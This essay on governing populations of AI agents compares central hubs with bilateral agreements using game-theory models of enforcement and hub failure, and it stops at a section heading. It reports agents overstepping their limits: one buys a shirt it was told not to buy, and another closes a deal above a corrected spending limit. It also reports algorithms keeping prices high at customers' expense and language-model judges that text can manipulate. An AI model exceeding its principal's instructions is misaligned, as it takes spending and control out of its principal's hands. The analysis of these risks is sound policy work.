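# Central arbiters or bilateral agreements: how to govern large populations of AI agents

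## What has to be governed, and who could do it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task in a loop: it plans a step, carries it out with the tools it has, observes the result and plans again. People and companies use agents to search, negotiate, book and buy. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When agents with different principals trade, neither principal controls the whole exchange, so the rules that keep it safe have to come from something other than one principal's instructions. They can come from a central body that everybody relies on, or from agreements between each pair of parties. Which works better for a large population of agents is an open question, and the answer may differ from one part of governance to another.

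*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical purchase that goes wrong. A company sends a purchasing agent into an online marketplace to buy server hardware from suppliers' seller agents, and authorises it to spend up to $20,000. Technical problems stretch the negotiation over a few days, and partway through someone at the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller can now act on the commitment, for instance by shipping the goods, and the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

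Without the marketplace, the purchasing agent is dealing with a seller's agent that it found on the open internet and that nobody vouches for. Something still has to settle who that agent is, which terms apply, how either side would notice a breach, who decides whether there was one, and who bears the loss. These are five functions: identity, rules, monitoring, judgment, and enforcement together with loss-bearing.

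A hub is a body that many parties rely on for one of these shared functions. An arbiter is a hub that decides whether a party broke a rule and what follows. A bilateral agreement is a set of terms that two parties choose for their own dealings, whoever enforces them. A contract between two firms, for example, is still bilateral if a court enforces it. Parties can handle each of the five functions through a hub or through bilateral agreements.

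| Function | What it has to settle | With a hub | Between the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is this agent, and for whom does it act? | A registry issues credentials that anyone can check | Each side checks the other directly and remembers the result |
| Rules | Which terms apply, and what do the words in them mean? | A marketplace sets terms of participation | The two sides negotiate a contract |
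| Monitoring | How does anyone notice a breach? | A platform watches all the transactions it carries | Each side keeps signed records and compares them with the other's |
| Judgment | Was there a breach, and whose was it? | An arbiter rules on the dispute | The parties settle, or each decides alone whether to go on dealing |
| Enforcement and loss-bearing | What happens to the party at fault, and who pays? | The hub suspends the offender or pays from a common fund | One side withholds payment, keeps a deposit or walks away |

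The functions depend on one another. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) opens with a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer can show that the order came through the shopper's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All of these records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task, so an arbiter would struggle to rule even though each party had monitored its own part. A US Senate bill of July 2026, S. 5051, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies' systems.

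It is also unclear who should pay when an agent exceeds its instructions. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November that the AI provider should bear the loss. That was one panellist's position. Shoppers' rights currently depend on details such as whether they paid by credit or debit card.

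*Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides what needs governing a little differently, into five areas for action: identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise. Most of this fits the functions above. Agent IDs belong under identity, incident reports under monitoring, and liability rules and insurance under loss-bearing. But none of the five areas covers judgment, a strange omission because a liability rule is of little use until somebody has decided what happened.

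### Federated and polycentric governance

Who can perform these functions depends heavily on how much the parties already share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and performs all five functions itself, so there is no need to choose who performs them.

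In federated governance, several organisations run agents under a common framework. The framework combines contractual terms on obligations, liability and dispute resolution with technical elements such as message formats, shared identity systems and monitoring across the whole population of agents.

Open environments have no common framework, and it is sensible to distrust strangers by default. Polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in one domain and parties choose which to rely on, can provide some order. To take part, an agent has to connect to infrastructure it trusts, find peers that follow the same voluntary standards, and verify that they do. This is still mostly a plan. Reid and colleagues report that technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but that no issuer of those credentials is widely trusted.

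The participants in a federated arrangement can write the framework themselves, or a single mediating party can set it, so a federated arrangement need not be centralised. Amazon, for example, sets the rules for sellers whose pricing software competes on its marketplace. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers within set limits. The suppliers' side is still human, but if suppliers also send agents, under a standing agreement with Walmart, the arrangement will be both federated and bilateral. A polycentric arrangement has several hubs, none of which everybody has to join.

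### Why the choice is rarely all or nothing

A hub that handles one function need not handle the others. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, describes a system in which a central body, perhaps a government, issues IDs to agents, and the agents themselves enforce norms by refusing to deal with anyone who lacks a verifiable ID or has a history of bad behaviour.

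Universities already work in roughly this way. eduGAIN connects the login systems of research and education bodies around the world, so that a student at one institution can use a service run by another. Internet2's *Questions for the InCommon Executive to Consider Regarding eduGAIN Adoption*, written for members of the American federation InCommon, explains that joining makes partnerships possible but each organisation still chooses its own partners. The hub handles identity and leaves each pair of organisations to decide whether to deal with each other.

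A market made up entirely of agents can divide the work too. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each and let the agents trade the employees' real belongings for a week. The company decided who took part, assigned the agents and ran the channel where they took turns posting. It left prices and terms to the agents, which haggled in ordinary language with no set protocol and no human sign-off. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. But the participants were colleagues and swapped the goods in person afterwards, so the experiment barely tested judgment or enforcement. Anthropic says the legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet.

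Judgment is probably the hardest function to leave to the two agents, because no agreement covers everything. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that a central platform can cope with gaps in the terms because it can step in when something goes wrong. Cryptocurrency protocols instead aim for terms so complete that software can carry them out with minimal reliance on courts or intermediaries. It is doubtful that agents can write such terms. They bargain in natural language, and Reid and colleagues warn that even a structured field with a name like "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to the two sides of a deal.

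Central mechanisms have a difficulty too, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, because they need an entity with real control over the agents' environment. Often no such entity exists, and where one does, it may have no interest in using its control to make the agents cooperate.

### Counting the links

The simplest argument for a hub is that it needs fewer connections. If n parties each connect to one hub, they need n links. If every pair needs its own agreement, they need n(n − 1)/2 agreements, because each party has n − 1 partners and each agreement joins two parties. For 1,000 agents, that is 1,000 links compared with 499,500 agreements. Adding another agent requires one new link with a hub, or 1,000 new agreements without one.

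Real networks have run into this problem. Internet2, the American research-network consortium that operates InCommon, notes that the work grows combinatorially when federations negotiate separately with one another. An earlier count by eduGAIN found more than 49 federations among its members and applicants, and covering every pair would have taken at least 1,176 bilateral agreements. eduGAIN now has over 80 federations, which would need at least 3,160. Agreements also have to be maintained after they are signed. *Technical Architecture Alternatives for Open Connectivity Roaming Hubbing Model*, published by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, recommends hubs for roaming partly because they give an operator a single place to go for testing, support and troubleshooting.

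Still, 499,500 is a worst case, and a misleading one for agents. Most pairs never meet. The 69 agents in Project Deal formed 2,346 possible pairs, and their 186 deals can have involved at most 186 of those pairs, or about 8%, though more pairs will have haggled without closing. The total also depends on whether one counts agents or principals. Agreements bind principals, and one principal may run a great many agents. Security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human principals. Those principals form about 144 million pairs, which is still a lot of agreements but several thousand times fewer than the more than a trillion pairs the agents form.

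Each agreement also takes effort to negotiate. Parties can reduce that effort by reusing standard terms, as open-source projects do when every contributor accepts the same licence, and agents that can bargain over a snowboard can presumably bargain over liability. Whoever writes the standard terms becomes a small hub for rules, while the two parties still handle the other functions themselves.

These objections weaken the case for central rules more than the case for central identity. A purchasing agent cannot tell from a standard contract who has just signed it. Bilateral identity checks are also harder to justify when most pairs meet rarely, if at all, because two strangers who will deal once have no shared history to rely on and little reason to do a thorough check. The count of links also leaves out a weakness of hubs, since it measures the effort of connecting agents but not the harm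 a failure would do. If a thousand agents connect through one hub, its failure affects all of them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

An agreement also has to hold when one party would gain by breaking it. The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a buyer and a seller must each act before seeing what the other does. Cooperating means paying or shipping as promised, and defecting means breaking the promise. The first number in each cell is the buyer's payoff and the second is the seller's.

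| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the seller cooperates, the buyer gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the seller defects, the buyer gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The buyer does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for the seller. So two players who each reason correctly about their own interests get 1 each, when they could have gotten 2 each by cooperating.

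Language models play the game much as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games of this general type, including one with exactly these payoffs. When the models played only once and had no mechanism to support cooperation, all of them defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they used extended reasoning.

A bare promise between strangers therefore achieves nothing here, because it doesn't change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for defecting would make cooperation the better choice, since it lowers the 3 to below 2 and the 1 to below 0. But then somebody must notice the defection, rule on it and collect the penalty, and the defector must not be able to come back the next day under another name. These are four of the five functions, and the fifth is setting the rule for what counts as defection. Other remedies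 include repeated dealings, reputation, contracts with side payments, and mediators that act for whoever delegates to them. A pair of agents can manage some of these without help.

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out everyone except the two players. When two sellers' agents both keep their prices high, they have solved their own dilemma, but their customers pay more. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms (older ones, not language models). The algorithms did not explicitly communicate with each other. No agreement between the sellers would protect the customers, and a single pair's records might show nothing wrong, so detecting the pattern takes someone who can see the whole market. This is a strong argument for a hub that monitors the market, although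 the hub would also be well placed to favour some of its members or itself, which researchers call capture.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Researchers can use formal models to work out exactly when a bilateral agreement holds, or how much damage a bad hub can do. This precision depends on assumptions, often that everyone observes every breach, which may not be true of AI agents. Experiments replace the idealised players with actual language models, but only in small settings. The games in *CoopEval* have two or three players and made-up payoffs, whereas a large population could have thousands of agents with money at stake.

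Older systems are more likely to have faced large scale, real losses and determined attackers. Web certificates, internet routing and financial clearing have had to divide these functions between central hubs and pairs of parties for decades. Their parties, however, are companies and institutions, which cannot copy themselves and mostly change their behaviour slowly. The registries and payment schemes now being built do involve agents, but they have almost no history of failure to learn from. Agents also often have no other agents to deal with yet. In the supplier negotiations and freight bookings that Reid and colleagues describe, the other party is still usually a person.

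## Models of enforcement: when bilateral agreements hold and when they need a third party

The prisoner's dilemma changes once the buyer and the seller expect to deal again, because each can make its future cooperation depend on how the other acts now. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and both sides play grim trigger, which means they cooperate until the other side defects and then defect in every later round.

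With the payoffs used earlier, a buyer who always cooperates gets 2 per round. The expected number of rounds, counting the current one, is 1/(1 − δ), so cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A buyer who defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, which comes to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Put another way, defecting gains 1 today and loses 1 in each later round, so it stops paying once the pair can expect at least one more round.

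Cooperation here needs no hub, but it breaks down easily. If one deal is ten times the usual size, defecting on it gains 10, so the pair must expect ten more ordinary rounds to keep cooperating, which means a δ of about 0.91. If both sides know which round is the last, they will defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. An agent that exists for a single purchase is always in its last round, but its principal usually has more deals to make, so the threat of losing future cooperation has to reach the principal.

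### Random partners

Now take n agents and pair them off at random in every round. Each agent remembers how its own partners treated it, punishes only the ones that cheated it, and hears nothing about anyone else's dealings. Cheating still gains 1. But it costs something only in those later rounds when the cheater happens to draw the same partner, and the chance of that is 1/(n − 1) each time. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cheating does not pay if

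δ/((1 − δ)(n − 1)) ≥ 1, or equivalently δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

This is again 1/2 for two agents, 0.99 for 100, and 0.999999 for a million. Each agent has to expect n − 1 more deals, or an average of one more with each possible partner.

The derivation assumes that all pairings are equally likely and all deals equally large. It also assumes that agents see their partners' moves without error, recognise past partners and never forget, and that nobody joins, leaves or changes name. The result is too pessimistic when pairings are not equally likely. An agent that deals with only k regular partners needs a δ of k/(k + 1), which is about 0.91 for ten partners, however many other agents there are. But assuming that names are fixed makes the result too optimistic, since software can change its name with almost no effort.

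Fixed partners are therefore the simplest remedy. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of these models, concludes that an effectively infinite population can support cooperation in essentially two ways. Either particular pairs or small groups deal with each other repeatedly, or everyone has access to some central source of information about their current partner. A large but finite population has a third option, which is to punish everybody.

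### Contagion

The lecture slides *Community Enforcement* (Pei, 2023) explain a strategy that *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) proposed for agents that cannot recognise one another. Everyone starts by cooperating. An agent that sees a defection defects against every partner from then on. The first defector turns its victim into a defector, the victim turns its next partner, and the number of defectors roughly doubles each round until most of the population has switched. Among a million agents, this takes a little over 20 rounds. With the payoffs used here, the δ needed to deter the first defection is about 0.97 by a rough calculation, far below 0.999999.

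The first problem is that an agent that has just seen its first defection may not want to defect in turn, because continuing to cooperate slows the collapse and prolongs the benefits of cooperation. Kandori avoided this by assuming that an agent loses a lot by cooperating with a defector, but the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. The second problem is that one mistake by one agent destroys cooperation for everyone.

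*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) adds an amnesty. After each round, all agents see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they forget the past and start cooperating again. Because an amnesty may soon end the collapse anyway, agents gain less from slowing it and become willing to punish. Sufficiently patient agents can then cooperate whatever the payoffs and population size. In the example with a million agents, if δ is 0.999, an amnesty after about 3% of rounds would be enough.

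A random number that everyone sees is itself a small piece of shared infrastructure. Ellison showed that very patient agents can cooperate without it by splitting the sequence of rounds into several separate games, but in that version occasional random mistakes eventually end cooperation. With the shared number, small random mistakes do little damage.

Agents that always defect are harder to deal with than agents that sometimes slip. An amnesty works only if everyone believes that the others will cooperate again, and an agent that keeps meeting defectors may reasonably stop believing it. Wolitzky argues that once the model allows even a little uncertainty of this kind, communities need sanctions aimed at particular offenders, which require extensive information and communication. A population of a million AI agents will surely contain some that are broken or malicious, so contagion looks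 like a poor basis for governing it.

Simple contagion also works badly for one-sided deals, in which a buyer decides whether to trust a seller and only the seller can cheat. Pei notes that it fails in this game. A buyer who has been cheated once still believes that most sellers are honest, so she would lose a good trade and gain nothing by refusing to trust the next one. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) found a strategy that works for large, very patient populations, but it relies on a long phase in which sellers cheat on schedule and buyers tolerate it, so it seems very unlikely that anyone would adopt it as a safety rule.

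### What strangers have to know

Enforcement is much easier when traders know how their current partner behaved last time. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) first considers traders who all have this information. If a trader cheats, his next partner, whoever that is, cheats him in return, and he then returns to good standing. A trader who fails to punish a cheater becomes due for punishment himself.

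The profit from honest trade is 1 and the profit from mutual cheating is 0. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets α, and the victim gets −β. Honesty then holds if δ is at least the larger of β/(1 + β) and (α − 1)/(1 + β). With the payoffs used here, α is 2 and β is 1, so both expressions equal 1/2. The condition does not depend on the number of traders or on who meets whom, so a million strangers can cooperate as easily as two old partners if they are well informed.

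But a list of who defected is not quite enough, because an agent that defected to punish a cheat would look like a cheat itself. Tewolde and colleagues therefore use a rule called standing, under which every agent starts as good and becomes bad only if it defects when all its partners were good. Applying the rule requires the partner's history, the histories of the partner's partners, and so on. Kandori proved more generally that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the labels are revised systematically.

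Someone has to revise the labels, and the labels have to stay attached to the right agents. Wolitzky describes how both became problems in online markets. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers often waited for a buyer's rating and retaliated if it was bad, so cheated buyers had a reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay restricted how sellers could rate buyers. A trader who can leave and return under a new name can never do worse than a newcomer. The known remedy is to treat newcomers badly for a while, which discourages traders from changing names but also penalizes honest newcomers.

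### A judge with no police

Telling everyone about every deal would be expensive, so Milgrom and colleagues ask how little information is enough to keep traders honest, taking medieval merchants as their example. In their model, no two traders meet twice. Without an institution, a trader's past cannot affect how future partners treat him, so everyone cheats at every opportunity. The paper then adds a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps records but cannot seize goods or jail anyone. Each deal has up to six steps.

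1. **Query.** Each trader pays the judge a fee, Q, to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. **Trade.** If both have made the query and neither has an unpaid judgment, they trade honestly. Otherwise they both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade.
3. **Complaint.** A trader whose partner cheated can complain, at a cost C, but only if he made the query.
4. **Judgment.** The judge establishes what happened and awards the victim damages, J.
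5. **Payment.** The cheater pays or refuses. Nobody can force him.
6. **Record.** The judge adds any unpaid judgment to a permanent record.

The cheater pays because refusing would cost him more. With an unpaid judgment on the record, no one will trade honestly with him again, and he loses the profit from every later deal, which is 1 − Q after the fee. So he pays as long as J is no more than (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ). The damages must also be at least 1, to cancel the gain from cheating, and at least C, or victims would not bother to complain. (If some value is lost when the cheater hands over the damages, the limits apply to what paying costs him.)

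With a fee of 0.2, a complaint cost of 0.5 and damages of 1, the system works if δ is at least 1/1.8, or about 0.56. In the most demanding case that Milgrom and colleagues tabulate, cheating is seven times as profitable as honest trade, a complaint costs three times an honest trade's profit, and half of any damages is lost before it reaches the victim. The system still works in that case if δ is at least 0.9.

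Querying a partner's record helps deter cheating against everyone, so each trader would prefer to leave it to others. The judge therefore hears complaints only from traders who have made a query, which gives each trader a reason to query for their own protection. When the system works, nobody cheats, so there are no complaints or damages and honest traders pay only the query fee.

| What agents know, and how they punish | δ needed with 2 agents | With 100 | With 1,000,000 |
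|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own past dealings; punish the partner who cheated them | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.999999 |
| Nothing about who anyone is; punish everybody | 0.5 | about 0.9 | about 0.97 |
| The current partner's latest conduct and whether it was justified | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any unpaid judgments, at a fee of 0.2 per query | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Two agents that deal with each other every day should do without a judge, but for strangers the judge's fee is well worth paying. Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, lecture slides on models of this kind, explains that intermediaries can help by turning one-off games between strangers into repeated games between the intermediary and each trader. Both strangers will use the judge again even if they never meet each other again.

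The model assumes that the judge is honest and always finds out who cheated. The second assumption is strong for AI agents, because their disputes will often be about what an instruction in ordinary language meant. The judge also needs some way to stop a cheater from returning under another name. At the Champagne fairs in France, which partly inspired the model, the organisers controlled who entered and left.

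The story is doubtful as history. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. This does not affect the mathematics, but it means the fairs are not proof that a large market once ran on reputation and private judges alone.

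### Why intermediate sizes do worst

In the judge's model information costs the same wherever a trader comes from. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, lets distance matter. Traders sit around a circle, and the distance between them can be geographic, economic or social. They trade in two periods with randomly drawn partners, and three things change with distance:

- Traders meet distant partners less often.
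- Trade with a distant partner is worth more.
- News of cheating in the first period is less likely to reach distant traders before the second.

In a small enough circle everybody is honest, because a cheater's next partner will probably have heard about the cheating. As the circle grows, more of the cheater's possible partners are too far away to hear about it. The cheater also has more to lose, since the newcomers are valuable partners, but Dixit reports that the first effect is larger for plausible numbers. Past a critical size, growth therefore leaves distant pairs without honest trade and also causes some pairs that used to trade honestly to stop.

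External enforcement, such as a court system, makes everyone honest at a fixed cost per trader. This is a waste of money in a small world, which can govern itself, but in a large one the gains from long-distance trade can cover the cost. Worlds of intermediate size do worst because they are too large to govern themselves but still too small for a court to be worth paying for. Even a very large world with a court may be worse off per trader than a small world without one.

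It's unclear where AI agents belong on this circle. Digital news travels easily over any distance, which should raise the critical size. But agents also have to believe the news, and one unknown agent's accusation against another is weak evidence. If social distance matters more than physical distance, agent markets could pass through the bad middle range as they grow, before anyone finds a court worth funding. This is speculation, and Dixit's model compares worlds of different sizes without describing how one grows into another.

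Leeson argues in *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* that large and diverse populations can also trade without an enforcer if people first send signals that reduce the social distance between them. He uses trade between groups in precolonial Africa as a case. In *How Important is State Enforcement for Trade*, he notes that international trade makes up about a quarter of the world economy, although private associations arbitrate its disputes with no supranational authority above them. However, national courts in most trading countries will enforce an arbitrator's award, which weakens this example.

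A compromise is to divide the market. *Two-Tier Market Institutions* (Dixit, 2004) models a system in which a local body monitors each part of the market, where it has good information, and a small upper tier passes news of cheating between the parts. The diamond trade has worked like this. Its world federation had twenty member exchanges, and the one in New York had about two thousand traders. If a trader refused to pay an award by one exchange's arbitrators, every other exchange received his name and photograph and posted them in its clubroom. The federation had to circulate this information but did not need to judge anything.

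Exclusion still depends on traders turning down profitable business with someone who never harmed them. Dixit is somewhat reassured by experiments in which people punish antisocial behaviour at their own expense. Software agents built to maximise a principal's profit may not do the same, so a system for agents has to make punishing worthwhile, as the law merchant's rules do.

### Mediators and contracts

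The remedies so far rely on the future. Two others can work in a single round.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) define a mediator as a third party to which players can delegate their decisions. The mediator sees who has delegated and acts only for those players, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. For each possible set of delegating players, the plan specifies one action for each member. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for the delegating player if only one does.

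| | Seller delegates | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Buyer cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller delegates, the buyer gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by doing anything else. If the seller cooperates or defects instead, the buyer does as well by delegating as by defecting. So delegating is never the worse choice, and the mediator achieves this without paying or punishing anyone. The mediator must control the delegated action, though, because a buyer who could take the decision back at the last moment would.

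Tewolde and colleagues define a contract as a set of payments between the players that depend on their actions and always sum to zero. Suppose a player who defects alone pays the other 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, more than the 1 from defecting too. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does, and if both cooperate, neither pays anything.

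Both parties must agree to the contract before it binds. Earlier research that Tewolde and colleagues cite showed that the prisoner's dilemma remains unsolved if each player can only commit to its own payments, without needing the other's consent. The payments must also be worth about as much to the recipient as to the payer.

Tewolde and colleagues cover these mechanisms in one theorem. It applies to any game that has a Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome where no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and another outcome that every player would prefer, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With a mediator or a contract, players can obtain the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium. If δ is high enough, they can also do so with repetition or with full reputation, which includes the histories of past partners and of those partners' partners. The equilibrium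 is subgame perfect, meaning that following the strategy remains in each player's interest at every point, even after someone has departed from it, so no player has to rely on empty threats.

All four proofs use a grim trigger. Players follow the better outcome as long as everybody does, and fall back to the original equilibrium if somebody deviates. Mediators and contracts add a stage in which players propose and approve the terms, and players also fall back if the right proposal does not win.

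Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that in the social dilemmas they study, universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. An agent that expects the other side to reject any contract and defect regardless gains nothing by accepting the contract, and loses by cooperating. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee that agents will reach it. In the researchers' experiments, the mechanisms differed widely in how often agents cooperated. A hub could help by publishing a default contract that each agent expects the others to accept, without judging or enforcing anything.

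### The enforcer behind the contract

In the contract example, the defector pays 1.5 because the model makes the payment automatic. In practice, a party that has broken its promise to cooperate could also break its promise to pay. Unless the two expect to deal again, a third party must be able to enforce the payment, such as a court, a platform that controls both accounts, or an escrow service that took deposits at the start. So a bilateral contract often depends on a hub for judgment and enforcement.

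The Cooperative AI Foundation's course lists both mediators and formal contracts as centralised infrastructure. Madmon and Tennenholtz make a similar point in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* about mediator-run payment schemes, which are better suited to commercial platforms that already charge for each call or transaction than to decentralised settings.

Dixit shows why weak outside enforcement can be worse than none. Suppose that two agents cooperate only because each fears losing the relationship, and that a mediocre court then opens. Agents that no longer trust each other can now use formal contracts and earn, say, 1.5 per round instead of 1, so each agent loses less by cheating. If f is what they earn after trust breaks down, cooperation requires a δ of at least 1/(3 − f), which is 1/2 when f is 1 and 2/3 when f is 1.5. Two agents with a δ of 0.6 could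 therefore cooperate and earn 2 per round each before the court opened, but can earn only 1.5 each afterward.

A good court would more than make up for this. But a hub that is only partly effective can leave regular partners worse off even while it helps strangers, which is a reason to let pairs with a long history opt out.

### Cheap bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase made the most ambitious case for bilateral agreements. He argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal that suits both, without a regulator. Bargaining is usually expensive and difficult, because people have to find each other, negotiate and enforce the result. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could remove most of these costs. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

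In one of Krier's examples, a family with an asthmatic child has an agent that announces a price for driving a diesel truck down their street. The delivery company's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour and either pays or goes around. Unlike a ban, the price lets through trips that are worth more than the harm they do. Krier thinks that negotiations which now take $10,000 in legal fees might one day cost pennies. If so, a central authority would need to write far fewer rules and would not have to guess at preferences that only the people involved know. Having to guess at them seems to me the greatest weakness of central regulation, and Krier is right to emphasize it.

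Krier concedes that enforcing a small deal may cost more than the deal is worth, and proposes automated escrow and reputation systems, which are also third parties. If the delivery company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, he wants a court that can compel payment, a role of the state he calls non-negotiable. Someone also has to decide which rights the parties start with, because who pays whom depends on whether the starting point is a right to clean air or a right to drive.

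A more serious problem is harm to outsiders, such as the customers of sellers who all keep their prices high. Coase would bring the outsiders into the bargain, and Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond to set the price a factory must pay them to pollute. That works if the residents already have the right to refuse the pollution. If they have to pay the factory to stop, each resident does best by letting the others pay, which is the prisoner's dilemma again with 10,000 players. Faster communication doesn't change those payoffs, so the residents need a binding contract among themselves and someone to enforce it.

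Some harms have no acceptable price. Krier's example is a person who intends to release a pathogen and is not looking for a deal. Krier leaves the prevention of such acts to the state.

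## Models of a hub that fails or is captured

In Milgrom and colleagues' model, the law merchant keeps strangers honest because the judge is assumed to be always available, always right and impossible to bribe. Real hubs can be unavailable, mistaken or corrupt, and fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

A hub has an availability failure when it stops working. If an identity registry goes offline, for example, no agent can check a new partner's credentials. A hub has an integrity failure when it keeps running but provides false information, as happened when intruders used the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar to issue certificates for other people's websites. A captured hub might provide only accurate information but list one seller's goods above better ones, or write rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

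Users notice an outage within minutes. A false credential can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it, and capture can go unnoticed for years because each biased decision may look reasonable on its own.

### More hubs

The obvious protection against outages is a spare hub. If two hubs are each down 1% of the time, independently, and either can serve all the agents, the agents are without a hub only 0.01% of the time.

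If any one of several hubs can vouch for any agent, an attacker needs to compromise only one of them. With n hubs, each compromised in a given year with chance p, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 hubs with a chance of 0.1% each, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. The system would suffer a failure about once every ten years, even though each hub would fail only about once in a thousand. An agent gains little by choosing the most secure hub for itself, because an attacker can impersonate it with a credential from the least secure one.

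A system can instead require hubs to agree. Suppose a credential needs signatures from two of three hubs, and each hub independently has a 1% chance of failing. The chance that two or more fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The table uses the same 1% for both kinds of failure.

| Signatures needed | Chance that the hubs cannot issue a true credential | Chance that attackers can obtain a false one |
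|---|---|---|
| One, from the only hub | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

Requiring signatures from two of three hubs protects against failure and capture better than relying on a single hub, but somebody has to pay for three hubs and every applicant has to wait for a second signature. The requirement helps much less when errors are common. If three arbiters each misjudge 25% of disputes, independently, their majority still misjudges about 16%.

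All these figures assume that the hubs fail independently. Suppose half of each hub's 1% risk comes from a flaw in software that all three run. The two-out-of-three rule then fails about 0.51% of the time, 17 times as often as before. Adding more hubs barely helps, because the shared flaw alone causes failure 0.5% of the time.

For AI arbiters, the shared component may be the model. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for decentralised auditing of AI systems, cites research in which language models acting as judges favoured longer answers and outputs from their own model family. Three arbiters that run on one model will therefore tend to make the same mistakes, and a text that manipulates one will probably manipulate the other two. In the proposed system, computer programs, language models and human experts all vote on pieces of an AI system's reasoning. This mixture is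 sensible because a program and a person are unlikely to share a flaw. The system reached 72.4% accuracy in tests, which was better than the alternatives but still left many ordinary errors.

### Losing everything at once

Suppose 1,000 pairs of agents each have something worth 1 at risk. The expected loss is 10 whether one hub protects them all and has a 1% chance of failing, or each pair protects itself and has a 1% chance of failing.

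The outcomes behind these averages are very different. With the hub, the population loses nothing in 99% of periods and all 1,000 in the other 1%. With independent pairs, it loses something in almost every period, usually between 4 and 16, and the chance of losing everything at once is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. An insurance fund that collects a little over 10 per period could cover the pairs' losses indefinitely, but a hub failure would cost it about a hundred periods' income. Equal averages do not make the two arrangements equally safe if a society cannot recover from the harm.

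Giving both arrangements the same 1% risk is a simplification. The hub's risk could be lower because it can afford specialists. If they cut the risk to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 1. But the risk could also be higher, because breaking into the hub is worth 1,000 times as much to an attacker as breaking into one pair.

The pairs may not be independent either. If they all copy the same contract or run the same model, one flaw can defeat them all, so they have a hub's risk without its specialists. I suspect this is more realistic for AI agents, since a handful of companies supply most of the models.

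### Attacks on networks with hubs

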